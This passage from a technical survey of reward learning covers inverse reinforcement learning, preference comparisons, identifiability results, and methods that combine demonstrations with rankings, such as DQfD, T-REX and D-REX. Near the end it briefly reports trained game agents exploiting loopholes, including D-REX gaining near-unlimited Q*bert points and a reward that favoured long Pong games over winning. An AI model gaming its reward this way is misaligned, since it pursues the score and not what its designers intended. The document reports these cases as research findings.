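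To produce these labels, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol annotated events in about 100,000 real-robot recordings, and people independently annotated the roughly 73,000 that the researchers kept. In one collection of 8,146 recordings, the two sets of annotations matched on the main type of event 88% of the time, and other reviewers examined the disagreements.

For the controlled test, Nie and colleagues trained several versions of the reward model from the same starting point. Two used the same additional recordings, but one learned from comparisons between whole attempts and the other from comparisons within an attempt. The researchers then added each model's progress score to a reward for success on four simulated tasks. The table shows the average success rate over training and at the end.

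| Reward | During training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 15% | 27% |
| Success + time labels | 20% | 46% |
| Success + time labels + whole-attempt comparisons | 19% | 47% |
| Success + time labels + within-attempt comparisons | 37% | 75% |
| Success + within-attempt comparisons only | 8% | 18% |

Adding whole-attempt comparisons to time labels brought essentially no gain, even though the model picked the successful attempt over the failed one in about 95% of new pairs. Such comparisons don't identify which parts of an attempt went well, since a failed attempt may go well until the last second and a successful one may include a dropped cup.

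Within-attempt comparisons nearly doubled average success during training. Another version sampled the same recordings with the comparison loss switched off and averaged only 19% success, so the extra recordings alone do not explain the gain.

The result is limited evidence against preference learning in general, because the whole-attempt comparisons trained a separate output, as in Robometer, and could affect the progress score only indirectly. In the 2017 method, such comparisons would have changed the step rewards directly. The test also left out Robometer's rewound videos and its comparisons between different tasks, so it does not contradict the gains Liang and colleagues measured with the full set.

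Within-attempt comparisons failed without time labels because the model's scores varied by only about 0.002 within an attempt. The model often ranked moments correctly, but the robot received almost no reward for progress. Rescaling the scores, as Christiano and colleagues did, might have fixed this, but Nie and colleagues used the scores as they were.

### When a progress reward is worse than none

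Nie and colleagues also compared complete systems on 40 simulated tasks in four groups. One of them was Robo-Dopamine, which learns to score the progress between pairs of states. The progress scores again supplemented a reward for success:

| Task group | Success only | Robo-Dopamine | Robometer | Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 37% | 37% | 34% | 47% |
| Object | 47% | 58% | 61% | 72% |
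| Goal | 66% | 64% | 56% | 76% |
| LIBERO-10 (longer tasks) | 27% | 32% | 41% | 55% |

Event2Reward beat the sparse reward in every group, while Robometer beat it in two and fell behind in the other two. Robometer's three-point deficit on the spatial tasks is small compared with the variation between runs, but its ten-point deficit on the goal tasks is harder to attribute to that variation. The progress scores entered the reward in the form that the shaping theorem covers, so they should not have changed which policy was best. They could still have slowed learning, and each robot had a limited number of steps.

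On six real-robot tasks, progress scores helped more consistently. After 30 minutes of training, the success rate on three tasks that required precise insertion, such as plugging in a cable, was 23% with the sparse reward, 38% with Robometer and 60% with Event2Reward. On three easier tasks, the rates were 67%, 82% and 90%, respectively. Event2Reward's developers ran all these comparisons themselves, though they adapted Robometer to each task with the same number of recordings as their own model.

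Adapting Event2Reward to a new real-world task took five successful and five flawed recordings, and labelling the events in the flawed ones took a person about a minute. That is far less work than designing a dense reward by hand. But the robots still received a separate reward for success, so someone had to define what counted as finishing the task.

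## What demonstrations and comparisons each reveal about a reward

Robometer and Event2Reward learn partly from recordings of successful attempts, in which they assume progress rises steadily with time. IRL instead treats such recordings as evidence of an unknown reward that the demonstrator was trying to maximise. Comparisons are also evidence about a reward. One formula can describe both kinds of data, so we can use it to work out what each leaves undetermined about the reward.

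### Rewards under which the expert is right

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), began by describing every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the current state. It is then the same whatever the expert does next, so a good action differs from a bad one only in where it leads. As Songhwai Oh derives in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the expert's policy is optimal exactly when the following holds in every state, for every alternative action:

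average V(next state) after the expert's action ≥ average V(next state) after the alternative

Here V is the return from a state if the agent follows the expert's policy from then on.

Suppose an expert in a corridor of three cells always walks right and then stays in the last cell. If the last cell gives a reward of 1 per step, the others give 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, the cells have values of 8.1, 9 and 10. Moving right always leads to a higher value, so this reward is consistent with the expert's behavior. It would still be consistent if the last cell gave 100, or if the middle cell gave 0.5. It would not be if the middle cell gave 5, because that cell would then have a value of 14 and the last only 10, so the expert should have stopped in the middle.

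A reward of 0 everywhere always passes too, since it makes the two sides equal. Ng and Russell therefore looked for rewards under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. That rule excludes the zero reward, but it comes from the algorithm's designers rather than the demonstrations.

### Matching what the expert does

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sought only a policy as good as the expert's, not the true reward. Their example was highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, lane changes and other factors.

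They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car. A policy's expected return then depends only on its feature expectations μ, the discounted total of each feature that the policy accumulates on average:

expected return = w · μ(policy)

If two policies have nearly the same feature expectations μ, they earn nearly the same return, whatever the reward weights are. An agent that matches the expert's lane use, speed and collisions therefore does about as well as the expert, even if nobody learns which of these the expert cared about.

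The algorithm alternates between guessing a reward and learning a policy:

1. Start with any policy and measure its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Train a new policy on those weights with ordinary reinforcement learning, and add it to the list.
4. Stop when no weights give the expert a lead of more than a small tolerance ε.

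At that point, for any true weights of limited size, at least one policy on the list performs within ε of the expert. A person can look through the policies and pick one, or the agent can choose among them at random, with probabilities set so that the mixture's feature expectations match the expert's.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop always ends, and that the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Their conservative bound is about 12,000 demonstrations for 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 1 on returns of up to 10, and 95% confidence. The designer still has to specify part of the reward by choosing the features. If the true reward depends on something outside that list, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how much the missing feature affects the reward.

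### Demonstrators who are not perfect

Real drivers take wrong turns. No single reward may make all their routes optimal, except one that is indifferent between them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treated a demonstration as a random choice that favours better trajectories. Many probability distributions over trajectories match the expert's average feature counts. They took the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no further preference between trajectories. In a deterministic world, where an action always has the same result, it has this form:

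P(trajectory) = exp(return of the trajectory) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(return) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra point of return makes a trajectory e (about 2.7) times as likely. Where chance affects the outcome, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that multiplies the formula by the probability of the chance events and assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour.

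Learning means finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of the log-probability has a simple form:

gradient = expert's average feature counts − feature counts the model expects

Suppose taxi drivers cover six miles of motorway on an average trip and the current weights predict four. The difference is +2, so training increases the reward for motorway miles. Training stops when the observed and predicted counts agree for every feature, the same matching condition that Abbeel and Ng used.

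An alternative is to model each action, rather than each trajectory, as a noisy choice. Ziebart and colleagues show the difference with three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their own model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that chooses action by action splits evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get one quarter each. The action-by-action model's probabilities can change on the return trip, where the junctions come in a different order, even though the routes are the same.

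The method was tested on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road map had over 300,000 road segments and 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route actually driven, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route and 77.3% for the action-by-action model. The gain over the fastest route indicates that the drivers cared about more than time. The model's improvement on the action-by-action model is statistically significant but small.

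### When a classifier supplies the reward

These methods take a lot of computation because each new guess at the reward requires a new policy, or at least a new calculation over the whole road map. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, avoids this by training the policy and the source of its reward together. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes GAIL as learning a policy without recovering a reward.

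GAIL trains a classifier, the discriminator, to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's. Its output D is the estimated probability that a given state and action came from the agent. The policy receives a reward of −ln D, which is high when the discriminator mistakes the agent's behaviour for the expert's, plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy.

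The discriminator's output is a poor reward to keep, because it depends on the current agent as well as on the expert. If it sees equal amounts of both, the best possible discriminator outputs

D = agent's frequency / (agent's frequency + expert's frequency)

for each combination of state and action. Suppose the expert brakes before a bend in 10% of steps. An agent that does so in 2% of steps gets a reward of 1.79 for braking, and one that does so in 30% of steps gets 0.29. The value of braking to the expert has not changed. Once the agent matches the expert perfectly, D is one half everywhere, and every action earns 0.69. A new agent trained on that final discriminator would have nothing to learn from. GAIL therefore removes the need to write a reward for the task at hand but may not produce one for the next task.

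### One formula for both kinds of data

The Bradley–Terry formula for comparisons and the formula Ziebart and colleagues used for demonstrations both contain the exponential of a return. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat them as a single model with different sets of options. A person chooses an option c from a set C with probability

P(c) = exp(β × return of c) / sum of exp(β × return) over all options in C

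The number β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost never errs. In a comparison, C contains the two clips on the screen, while in a demonstration it contains every trajectory the person could have produced.

The gradients also have the same form. For a demonstration, the gradient is the features of the chosen trajectory minus the average features of all trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. For a comparison, it is the features of the chosen clip minus the weighted average over the two clips. Averaging over two clips is easy, so a comparison can adjust a large neural network directly. The average over all trajectories changes with every update to the reward, and an IRL algorithm generally has to plan or train an agent again to estimate it.

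A demonstration has a further weakness in this model, since nobody observes which options the person had. For example, someone guiding a heavy robot arm by hand may move it slowly because it is hard to push. An algorithm that assumes the person could have chosen any speed will infer that slow movement is desirable. Comparisons avoid this problem because the person chooses between options shown on a screen.

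Jeon and colleagues extend the formula to other kinds of evidence. They treat switching a robot off as choosing to have it stay where it is rather than letting it continue. They also treat writing a reward by hand as a choice among all the rewards the designer might have written, with each judged by the behaviour it would produce in the training environment. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and stays uncertain about situations the designer did not consider.

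### Three routes past a rug

A small example shows how the evidence differs. A robot can reach its goal by going around a rug or across it, or it can stay where it is. Four candidate rewards are equally likely at the start, and β is 1. The table gives the return of each trajectory under each candidate. The last two columns give each candidate's probability after a person demonstrates going around the rug, and after a person instead prefers a clip of going around to one of going across.

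| Candidate reward | Around | Across | Stay | After the demonstration | After the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal and spare the rug | 2 | 1 | 0 | 34% | 28% |
| Reach the goal | 2 | 2 | 0 | 24% | 19% |
| Spare the rug | 2 | 0 | 2 | 24% | 34% |
| Nothing matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17% | 19% |

The demonstration favours the reward that depends on both things, because the person turned down both alternatives. The comparison doesn't show whether the person values reaching the goal, because both clips reach it. It raises the probability of the third candidate most, although a robot trained on that reward might never leave its starting point.

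The demonstration shows that going around is probably best but reveals little about which failure is worse, crossing the rug or staying put. If the person is next asked to compare those two and prefers crossing the rug, the probability that only the rug matters drops from 24% to 5%, and the probability of the first candidate rises to 43%.

The zero reward also no longer explains the demonstrations as well as the first candidate does. It predicts that a person would go around the rug 33% of the time, while the first candidate predicts 67%. Ten demonstrations of that route would multiply the odds of the first candidate over the zero reward by about 1,000.

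### What unlimited data would leave open

More data does not always narrow the candidates down to one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards remain possible when the data is unlimited. Their theorems assume the following:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent can see which state it is in.
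- Trajectories never end, though an episode can finish in a final state that pays 0 for ever. The discount factor lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- The reward can depend on the state, the action and the next state, and the environment's transition probabilities stay fixed.
- People produce the data exactly as the algorithm assumes, and the algorithm knows β.

The table shows what stays open in each case. "Clips" here can start anywhere and have any length, including a single step or none.

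| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal wherever the expert goes, and almost everything elsewhere |
| Demonstrations by a noisy expert | Shaping terms, how reward divides between the chance outcomes of an action, and steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping terms with equal potential in all starting states, and steps nobody can reach |
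| Noisy comparisons of clips | Only steps that are impossible in the environment |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | At least the scale and impossible steps, and in some environments any change that preserves the order of the step rewards and keeps 0 at 0 |

In the first row, we assume that an optimal expert takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so any action the expert never takes in a state they visit must be suboptimal. This assumption is stronger than the one in the corridor example. It rules out the zero reward, which makes every action optimal, unless the expert tries every action in every state they visit.

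Adding a shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Noisy demonstrations cannot reveal whether a reward contains such a term, because it doesn't change the choices of a demonstrator who looks ahead. When episodes never end, a constant added to the reward at every step is a shaping term with the same potential Φ in every state, so demonstrations can't reveal it either. When episodes do end, the constant gives demonstrators a reason to finish earlier or later, so their behaviour can reveal it.

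Clip comparisons also determine the constant that could be added to every step's reward, but only because the theorem allows clips of different lengths. For example, a preference between one step and no steps shows whether that step's reward is above 0. The usual set-up compares clips of equal length, so adding a constant to every step's reward changes both totals by the same amount and doesn't affect the preference.

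Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities in the noisy-choice formula unchanged, so the data determine only the product of β and the reward. Noisy data give a definite scale in the theorems because β is assumed to be known.

#### Why mistakes are informative

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because the error rate shows how large the gap in reward is. Suppose a delivery robot can take a safe route that earns 1 or a risky route that earns 3 half the time and nothing the other half. The risky route is better because it earns 1.5 on average. If success on the risky route earned only 1.5, its average would be 0.75 and the safe route would be better. A person who never errs ranks success, safety and failure in the same order in both cases. A noisy person with β = 1 prefers success to the safe outcome 88% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second.

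That information is reliable only if the assumption about errors is correct. Skalse and colleagues note that the size of the gap could not be inferred under many other kinds of noise, and that measuring an error rate requires repeated answers to the same question. The labellers in the 2017 experiments judged a few thousand pairs, most of them presumably once.

The clip theorem also assumes that people add up the rewards within a clip. If they judge by regret instead, their answers depend only on the optimal advantages. According to the same paper, these advantages do not determine shaping terms or how reward is divided between chance outcomes. Comparisons would then reveal no more about the reward than noisy demonstrations do.

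#### When the environment changes

Within one environment, much of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues show that most of these data sources provide enough information to find an optimal policy. The exception in the table is error-free comparisons of clips, which don't provide enough in some environments because of cases like the risky route.

A reward learned from demonstrations can fail when it is used in a different environment, for example when it moves from a simulator to a real robot. Suppose a robot slips on one step in ten. One reward gives 1 for a clean step and −9 for a slip, while another gives 0 for both. Both average 0 per step, so they lead to the same demonstrations. On a wetter floor, where the robot slips half the time, the first reward averages −4 per step, while the second still averages 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities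 change, a reward learned from demonstrations could give an action any average value. The proof requires a reward that depends on the next state, as it does here. Comparing a clip that contains a slip with one that does not would distinguish the two rewards.

The theorems also bear on whether to combine demonstrations with comparisons. Using two sources of data narrows down the reward more than using either alone if each rules out rewards that the other does not. But with unlimited answers from people who fit the model, noisy clip comparisons already determine everything about the reward except its values on impossible steps, so demonstrations would add nothing. The reason to collect demonstrations is that answers are limited, a situation the theorems do not cover.

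### What comparisons add

Comparisons can supply information that an expert's demonstrations rarely contain, because experts seldom do badly on purpose. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user likes state A best, then B, then C, but an agent has learned the order A, C, B. The agent behaves perfectly as long as it can reach A. If A becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the state the user likes least. One reliable comparison of B and C would reveal the error, but watching the agent while A is available would not, nor would more demonstrations of going to A.

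An optimal expert's demonstrations barely constrain the reward in states the expert never visits, except that the reward can't make those states worth reaching. For example, demonstrations from a careful driver who never skids don't show which of two skids is worse. People can compare the two skids without having to produce either.

The judge also does not have to be able to do the task. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues compare the judge to a sports coach, whose feedback helps athletes who perform better than the coach could.

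An agent can sometimes outperform the demonstrator by learning from demonstrations alone. Abbeel and Ng guarantee performance close to the expert's, and GAIL aims to reproduce the expert's behaviour, mistakes included, but an algorithm that models mistakes can correct for them. In the rug example, a demonstrator whose true reward was the first candidate would go around only 67% of the time, while an agent that inferred this reward and maximised it would always go around. This works when errors are random and the right behaviour appears somewhere in the data. Comparisons can go further, because the agent keeps producing new attempts, and people can rank two attempts even when both are better than anything they could demonstrate.

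### What comparisons lack

A comparison carries at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration selects one trajectory from many. With four actions and 20 steps, there are 4²⁰ possible action sequences, about a trillion, so a demonstration could carry up to 40 bits. It usually carries less about the reward, because many different rewards would lead to the same route. Even so, when Jeon and colleagues let an algorithm choose the most informative type of feedback, it chose demonstrations while little was known about the reward and comparisons later, for fine-tuning.

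The more serious limitation is that the clips show only the agent's own behaviour. If a robot arm has never stacked one brick on another, no clip shows a stack, so people can't favour stacking in their answers. They can favour whatever looks closest to stacking, such as touching the brick, and hope that the agent gets further. A demonstration shows a finished stack and a way to build it from the start of training.

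### Telling a goal from a mistake

To infer a goal from what people do, an algorithm has to assume something about the mistakes they make, however many demonstrations or comparisons it has. If a driver passes the turning for the shop, they may have wanted to go somewhere else or they may have forgotten to turn, and the behaviour is the same either way.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a pair made up of a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The algorithm sees only the behaviour. For any reward, some planner produces exactly that behaviour, so observation alone cannot rule out any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about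 what is.

The noisy-choice formula contains a small version of the problem. Its probabilities depend on β multiplied by the return, so a person with β = 1 and returns of 2, 1 and 0 for the three routes chooses each route with the same probability as a person with β = −1 and returns of −2, −1 and 0. The second person has the opposite preferences and most often picks what they like least. Every algorithm that uses the formula assumes that β is positive. Papers seldom discuss this assumption because it seems so natural, but no data supports it.

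Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Once a program contains the person's behaviour, a few more lines are enough to produce any of these absurd explanations:

- The person has a reward of 0 everywhere and acts as they do regardless of reward.
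- The person always takes the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for everything else.
- The person always takes the lowest immediate reward, and those rewards have the opposite sign.

A sensible explanation of a person's behavior is probably longer, because it has to describe the person's biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the person would have to include the size of each such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and the lengths also depend on the programming language used to measure them. The claim that a reward and its negative are about equally simple is better supported, since reversing both the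 planner and the reward takes hardly any extra code.

Watching a person who may make mistakes in more environments does not help, because a planner can contain a different mistake for every situation. More environments can reduce ambiguity about the reward only if the expert is assumed to be optimal. In the worst case, an agent that acts on the wrong explanation of the person's behavior loses at least half of the most it could lose.

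People nevertheless infer each other's goals all the time, and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are reasonable and which mistakes are typical. An algorithm also needs such assumptions and has to get them from a source other than observed behaviour.

Their paper is about IRL, but answering a comparison is also human behavior, and the answer can be wrong. With comparisons, the mistakes that matter are in how a person judges behavior rather than in how they perform the task. A poor driver may judge driving well, in which case it is safer to assume that their answers are nearly correct than that their driving is nearly optimal. In other tasks the judge may misunderstand what leads to success, like the viewers in Marklund and Van Roy's example who believed that a robot could pass through walls. Random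 errors average out over many answers, but systematic errors like this one end up in the learned reward.

### Watching someone who is still learning

People often make choices while they are still learning how to get what they want, and the resulting systematic error is common enough to deserve its own model. A new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before discovering a taste for thrillers, so their early choices are a poor guide to that taste. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a reward an observer can infer from a learner's choices alone, when only the learner sees the reward for each choice.

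They first assume only that the learner's average regret per choice approaches zero in the long run. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. For example, if regret grows like the square root of the number of choices, a learner loses about 10 points over 100 choices and 100 points over 10,000, so the average loss per choice falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

An observer can then learn which option is best by predicting a reward of 1 for the learner's most recent choice and 0 for every other option. In the simplest setting, where the learner faces the same choice each time, the total regret from following these predictions is at most 1 point more than the learner's. When there are several situations, the observer remembers the last choice in each, and the extra regret is at most 1 point per situation.

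This predicted reward has the same form as one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations, and it contains no information beyond what imitation requires. The observer cannot be sure of learning more, because someone who has settled on the best option does not reveal how much worse the others are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any prediction method, there is a learner for whom the error in the full reward function never shrinks on average.

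The observer can do better if the learner keeps making noisy choices, with a known β, while their estimates of the rewards approach the truth. The observer can then infer the differences between rewards from how often the learner chooses each option. If β is 1 and the learner ends up choosing three films 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the best film is worth ln(60/30) = 0.69 more than the second, which is worth ln(30/10) = 1.10 more than the third. The frequencies don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so the method fixes the sum of the rewards in advance. Early choices distort the frequencies, but their share shrinks as more choices come in.

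These results are about idealised learners, and some cases are still conjectures. They are consistent with the earlier results, in which a person who always chooses the best option reveals the least about the others. Occasionally asking the subscriber to compare two films they no longer watch would provide some of that missing information, if the answers are reliable.

### Is preference learning a kind of IRL?

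Researchers disagree about whether learning a reward from preferences counts as IRL, partly because they define IRL differently. Gleave and colleagues describe IRL as inferring a reward from demonstrations and call preference comparisons an alternative approach. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls some preference methods an alternative to classical IRL because they use pairs of trajectories instead of single ones, though it also uses the term "preference-based (inverse) reinforcement learning".

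Others see more continuity. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the preference learning behind language models as similar "in spirit" to IRL. The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues treats IRL as a branch of imitation learning, and introduces preference learning as one of several methods inspired by, extending or combined with imitation learning. Jeon and colleagues and Skalse and colleagues avoid the question by grouping both under the wider heading of reward learning.

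Preference learning counts as IRL if IRL is defined broadly enough. Armstrong and Mindermann define IRL as inferring a reward from observed human behaviour, which includes choosing between two clips. But it also includes pressing an off switch and every other human action, so the definition is too broad to distinguish IRL from other methods in the field.

"Extension" seems the best word for the inference problem, because the formula is the same and only the set of options the person chooses from differs. The limit that Armstrong and Mindermann identified therefore also applies to preference learning. The word describes the algorithms less well. Preference learning can update its reward without planning, and it does not require someone who can do the task. It also lacks the guarantee that made Abbeel and Ng's method attractive, that the learned policy will be nearly as good as the expert's,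 because there may be no expert to compare it with.

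## Training on demonstrations and comparisons together

Researchers have combined demonstrations with comparisons because people can answer only a limited number of comparison questions, and an untrained agent's clips rarely show success. Demonstrations would be unnecessary if answers were unlimited. Researchers have used them to train the policy, to train the reward model, or to decide which parts of a clip a comparison is about.

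In most experiments, a program with access to the true reward made the comparisons. The main exceptions are user studies with a robot arm and a few small tests with human labellers.

### Imitation first, then comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations to the 2017 method to guide exploration and save labelling time. Before training began, an expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games. Training then had four stages:

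1. The policy learns to imitate the recordings.
2. The policy plays, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from its games.
3. The reward model learns from the answers. The policy then trains on the recordings again, this time with predicted rewards.
4. The policy plays for 100,000 steps and learns from the predicted rewards. The annotator compares some of the new clips, and the reward model learns from all the answers so far. This stage repeats 500 times.

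The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, and other runs used a half, a quarter or a sixth of that number.

The learning algorithm, deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), trains a network to estimate the return from each action. The agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. For steps in the demonstrations, an extra loss pushes the estimate for the expert's action to at least 1 above the others. The demonstrations stay in the training data throughout, so the agent keeps imitating the expert while it learns from the reward model.

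In some runs, the reward model was also trained on the recordings. A program paired each of the agent's first 1,000 clips with a random clip from the recordings and labelled the expert's clip as better. These extra comparisons took no human time. This is similar to GAIL, which also rewards behaviour for looking like the expert's.

Demonstrations helped most in games that are hard to explore. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. In *Q\*bert*, agents did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone. A fifth of the recorded demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement.

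Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Recording them took about 12 to 84 minutes of play per game, while halving the full labelling schedule saves about four and a half hours. These estimates rest mainly on runs with automatically generated labels; people labelled clips only in the other runs.

The comparisons also helped, and about 1,000 of them were enough for the agents to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Ibarz and colleagues call the agents superhuman in *Pong* and *Enduro*, but their benchmark was the game tester, who lost at *Pong* by eight points on average. In six other games, the agents scored well below the tester. With the full schedule and automatic labels, they scored 3,000 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the tester averaged 33,220, and 500 in *Seaquest*, where the tester averaged 74,374.

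Weak demonstrations also hurt performance. In *Enduro*, agents scored about 1,600 without demonstrations and 1,200 with demonstrations and automatic labels. In *Breakout*, the tester never used the winning strategy of tunnelling behind the wall, and labels that favoured the tester's clips lowered the agents' scores. Phasing out the imitation loss helped in *Enduro* but hurt in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, so someone has to judge how far to trust the demonstrator in each game.

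The method was also fragile. When the researchers accidentally blanked out the score display slightly differently in the recorded demonstrations than on the agent's screen, the agent's scores fell to zero in the games that depended on demonstrations.

### Extrapolating from ranked demonstrations

An imitation loss keeps the agent's behavior close to the demonstrator's. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) dropped this loss and used demonstrations only to learn a reward. Their method, T-REX, uses demonstrations ranked from worst to best, all of which may be poor. If faster runs always rank higher, the reward model can learn to reward speed, and an agent trained on that reward may run faster than any demonstration. Standard IRL would instead look for a reward that makes the demonstrated speeds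 close to optimal.

T-REX trains its reward model with the same Bradley–Terry loss as the 2017 method. It cuts a clip from each of two recordings and treats the clip from the better recording as the better clip. Some of these labels are wrong, but cutting clips turns 12 recordings, which form only 66 pairs, into thousands of training examples. In most of the Atari experiments, the clip from the better recording also had to start no earlier in the game than the other clip, which favours rewards that rise as the game progresses. The agent then trains on the finished reward model without further feedback.

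*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need to supply a ranking. Its method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator and then replaces some of the clone's actions with random ones. The Atari experiments used 20 recordings at each of five noise levels, from 2% to 100% random actions. D-REX ranks the less noisy recordings higher, on the assumption that more noise means worse play, and passes the ranked recordings to T-REX.

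The table shows each method's score next to the score of the best demonstration it received. The demonstrations came from partly trained agents. For T-REX, a program ranked them by their true scores.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Rider* | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| *Breakout* | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| *Enduro* | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
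| *Hero* | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| *Pong* | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| *Q\*bert* | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| *Seaquest* | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| *Space Invaders* | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in six of seven games and on two simulated robots. Both sets of scores come from the best of three training runs. The huge *Q\*bert* scores are weaker evidence than they look, because D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The T-REX agent found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge, even though its learned reward predicted the true score poorly. In *Pong*, the reward T-REX learned was higher for long games than for winning ones.

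#### When extrapolation works

Brown, Goo and Niekum proved a condition under which the trained policy is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator. It applies when the learned reward is a weighted sum of features and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1:

best possible return − demonstrator's return > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, γ is the discount factor, and d is the largest difference in any feature's discounted total between the best policy and the trained one. If e is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the last term is 20, so the guarantee holds only if the demonstrator's return is more than 20 points below the best return. Poor demonstrators are easier to beat because the trained policy can still outperform them despite larger errors.

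Nobody can check this condition without knowing the true reward, and it covers errors in every state, including states that no recording shows. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) similarly criticizes both methods for training the agent on a fixed reward, which becomes a problem when the agent reaches states absent from the demonstrations. The paper also questions whether more noise always means worse performance in complex tasks.

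#### Human rankings and human play

T-REX performed surprisingly well with human rankings. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared the same Atari recordings, giving six answers per pair. The majority answers matched the true order in only 59% to 88% of cases, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games.

In another test, novices recorded the demonstrations, which were still ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best novice in three of five games, including *Video Pinball*, where it scored 20,000 against 4,210. But in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it scored 0 against 2,600. Brown and colleagues attribute such failures to mazes where the player has to balance several aims. Another likely reason is that T-REX doesn't train the policy on the recordings, so the agent has to find its own way to the key.

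T-REX used far fewer comparisons than Ibarz and colleagues' method. It scored higher in *Breakout*, *Q\*bert* and *Seaquest*, and lower in the other four games that both groups tested. Brown and colleagues contrast their 66 comparisons with 3,400 for the earlier method, but the scores they quote for that method come from its full schedule of 6,800.

### Demonstrations as a prior over rewards

A physical robot cannot practise for 50 million steps, and its owner will not answer thousands of questions. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, designed a method called DemPref for this situation. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and keeps track of how probable each set of weights w is. At first, all weights within a fixed limit are equally likely. After the demonstrations, their probability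 is

P(w) ∝ exp(β × total return of the demonstrations under w)

This formula leaves out Z, the sum over all possible trajectories that makes maximum entropy IRL computationally demanding. Omitting Z makes the demonstrations less informative. In the example of the robot and the rug, going around the rug has a return of 2 under three of the four candidate rewards, so the formula would give each of those three a probability of 32% and the zero reward 4%. This nearly rules out the zero reward, but comparisons are still needed to distinguish between the other three.

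The robot then generates pairs of trajectories, chosen so that either answer would rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. In the full version of DemPref, the person ranks the two new trajectories together with their own demonstration, and the top-ranked trajectory replaces the demonstration in the next question. Every question therefore includes at least one option reasonably close to what the person wants.

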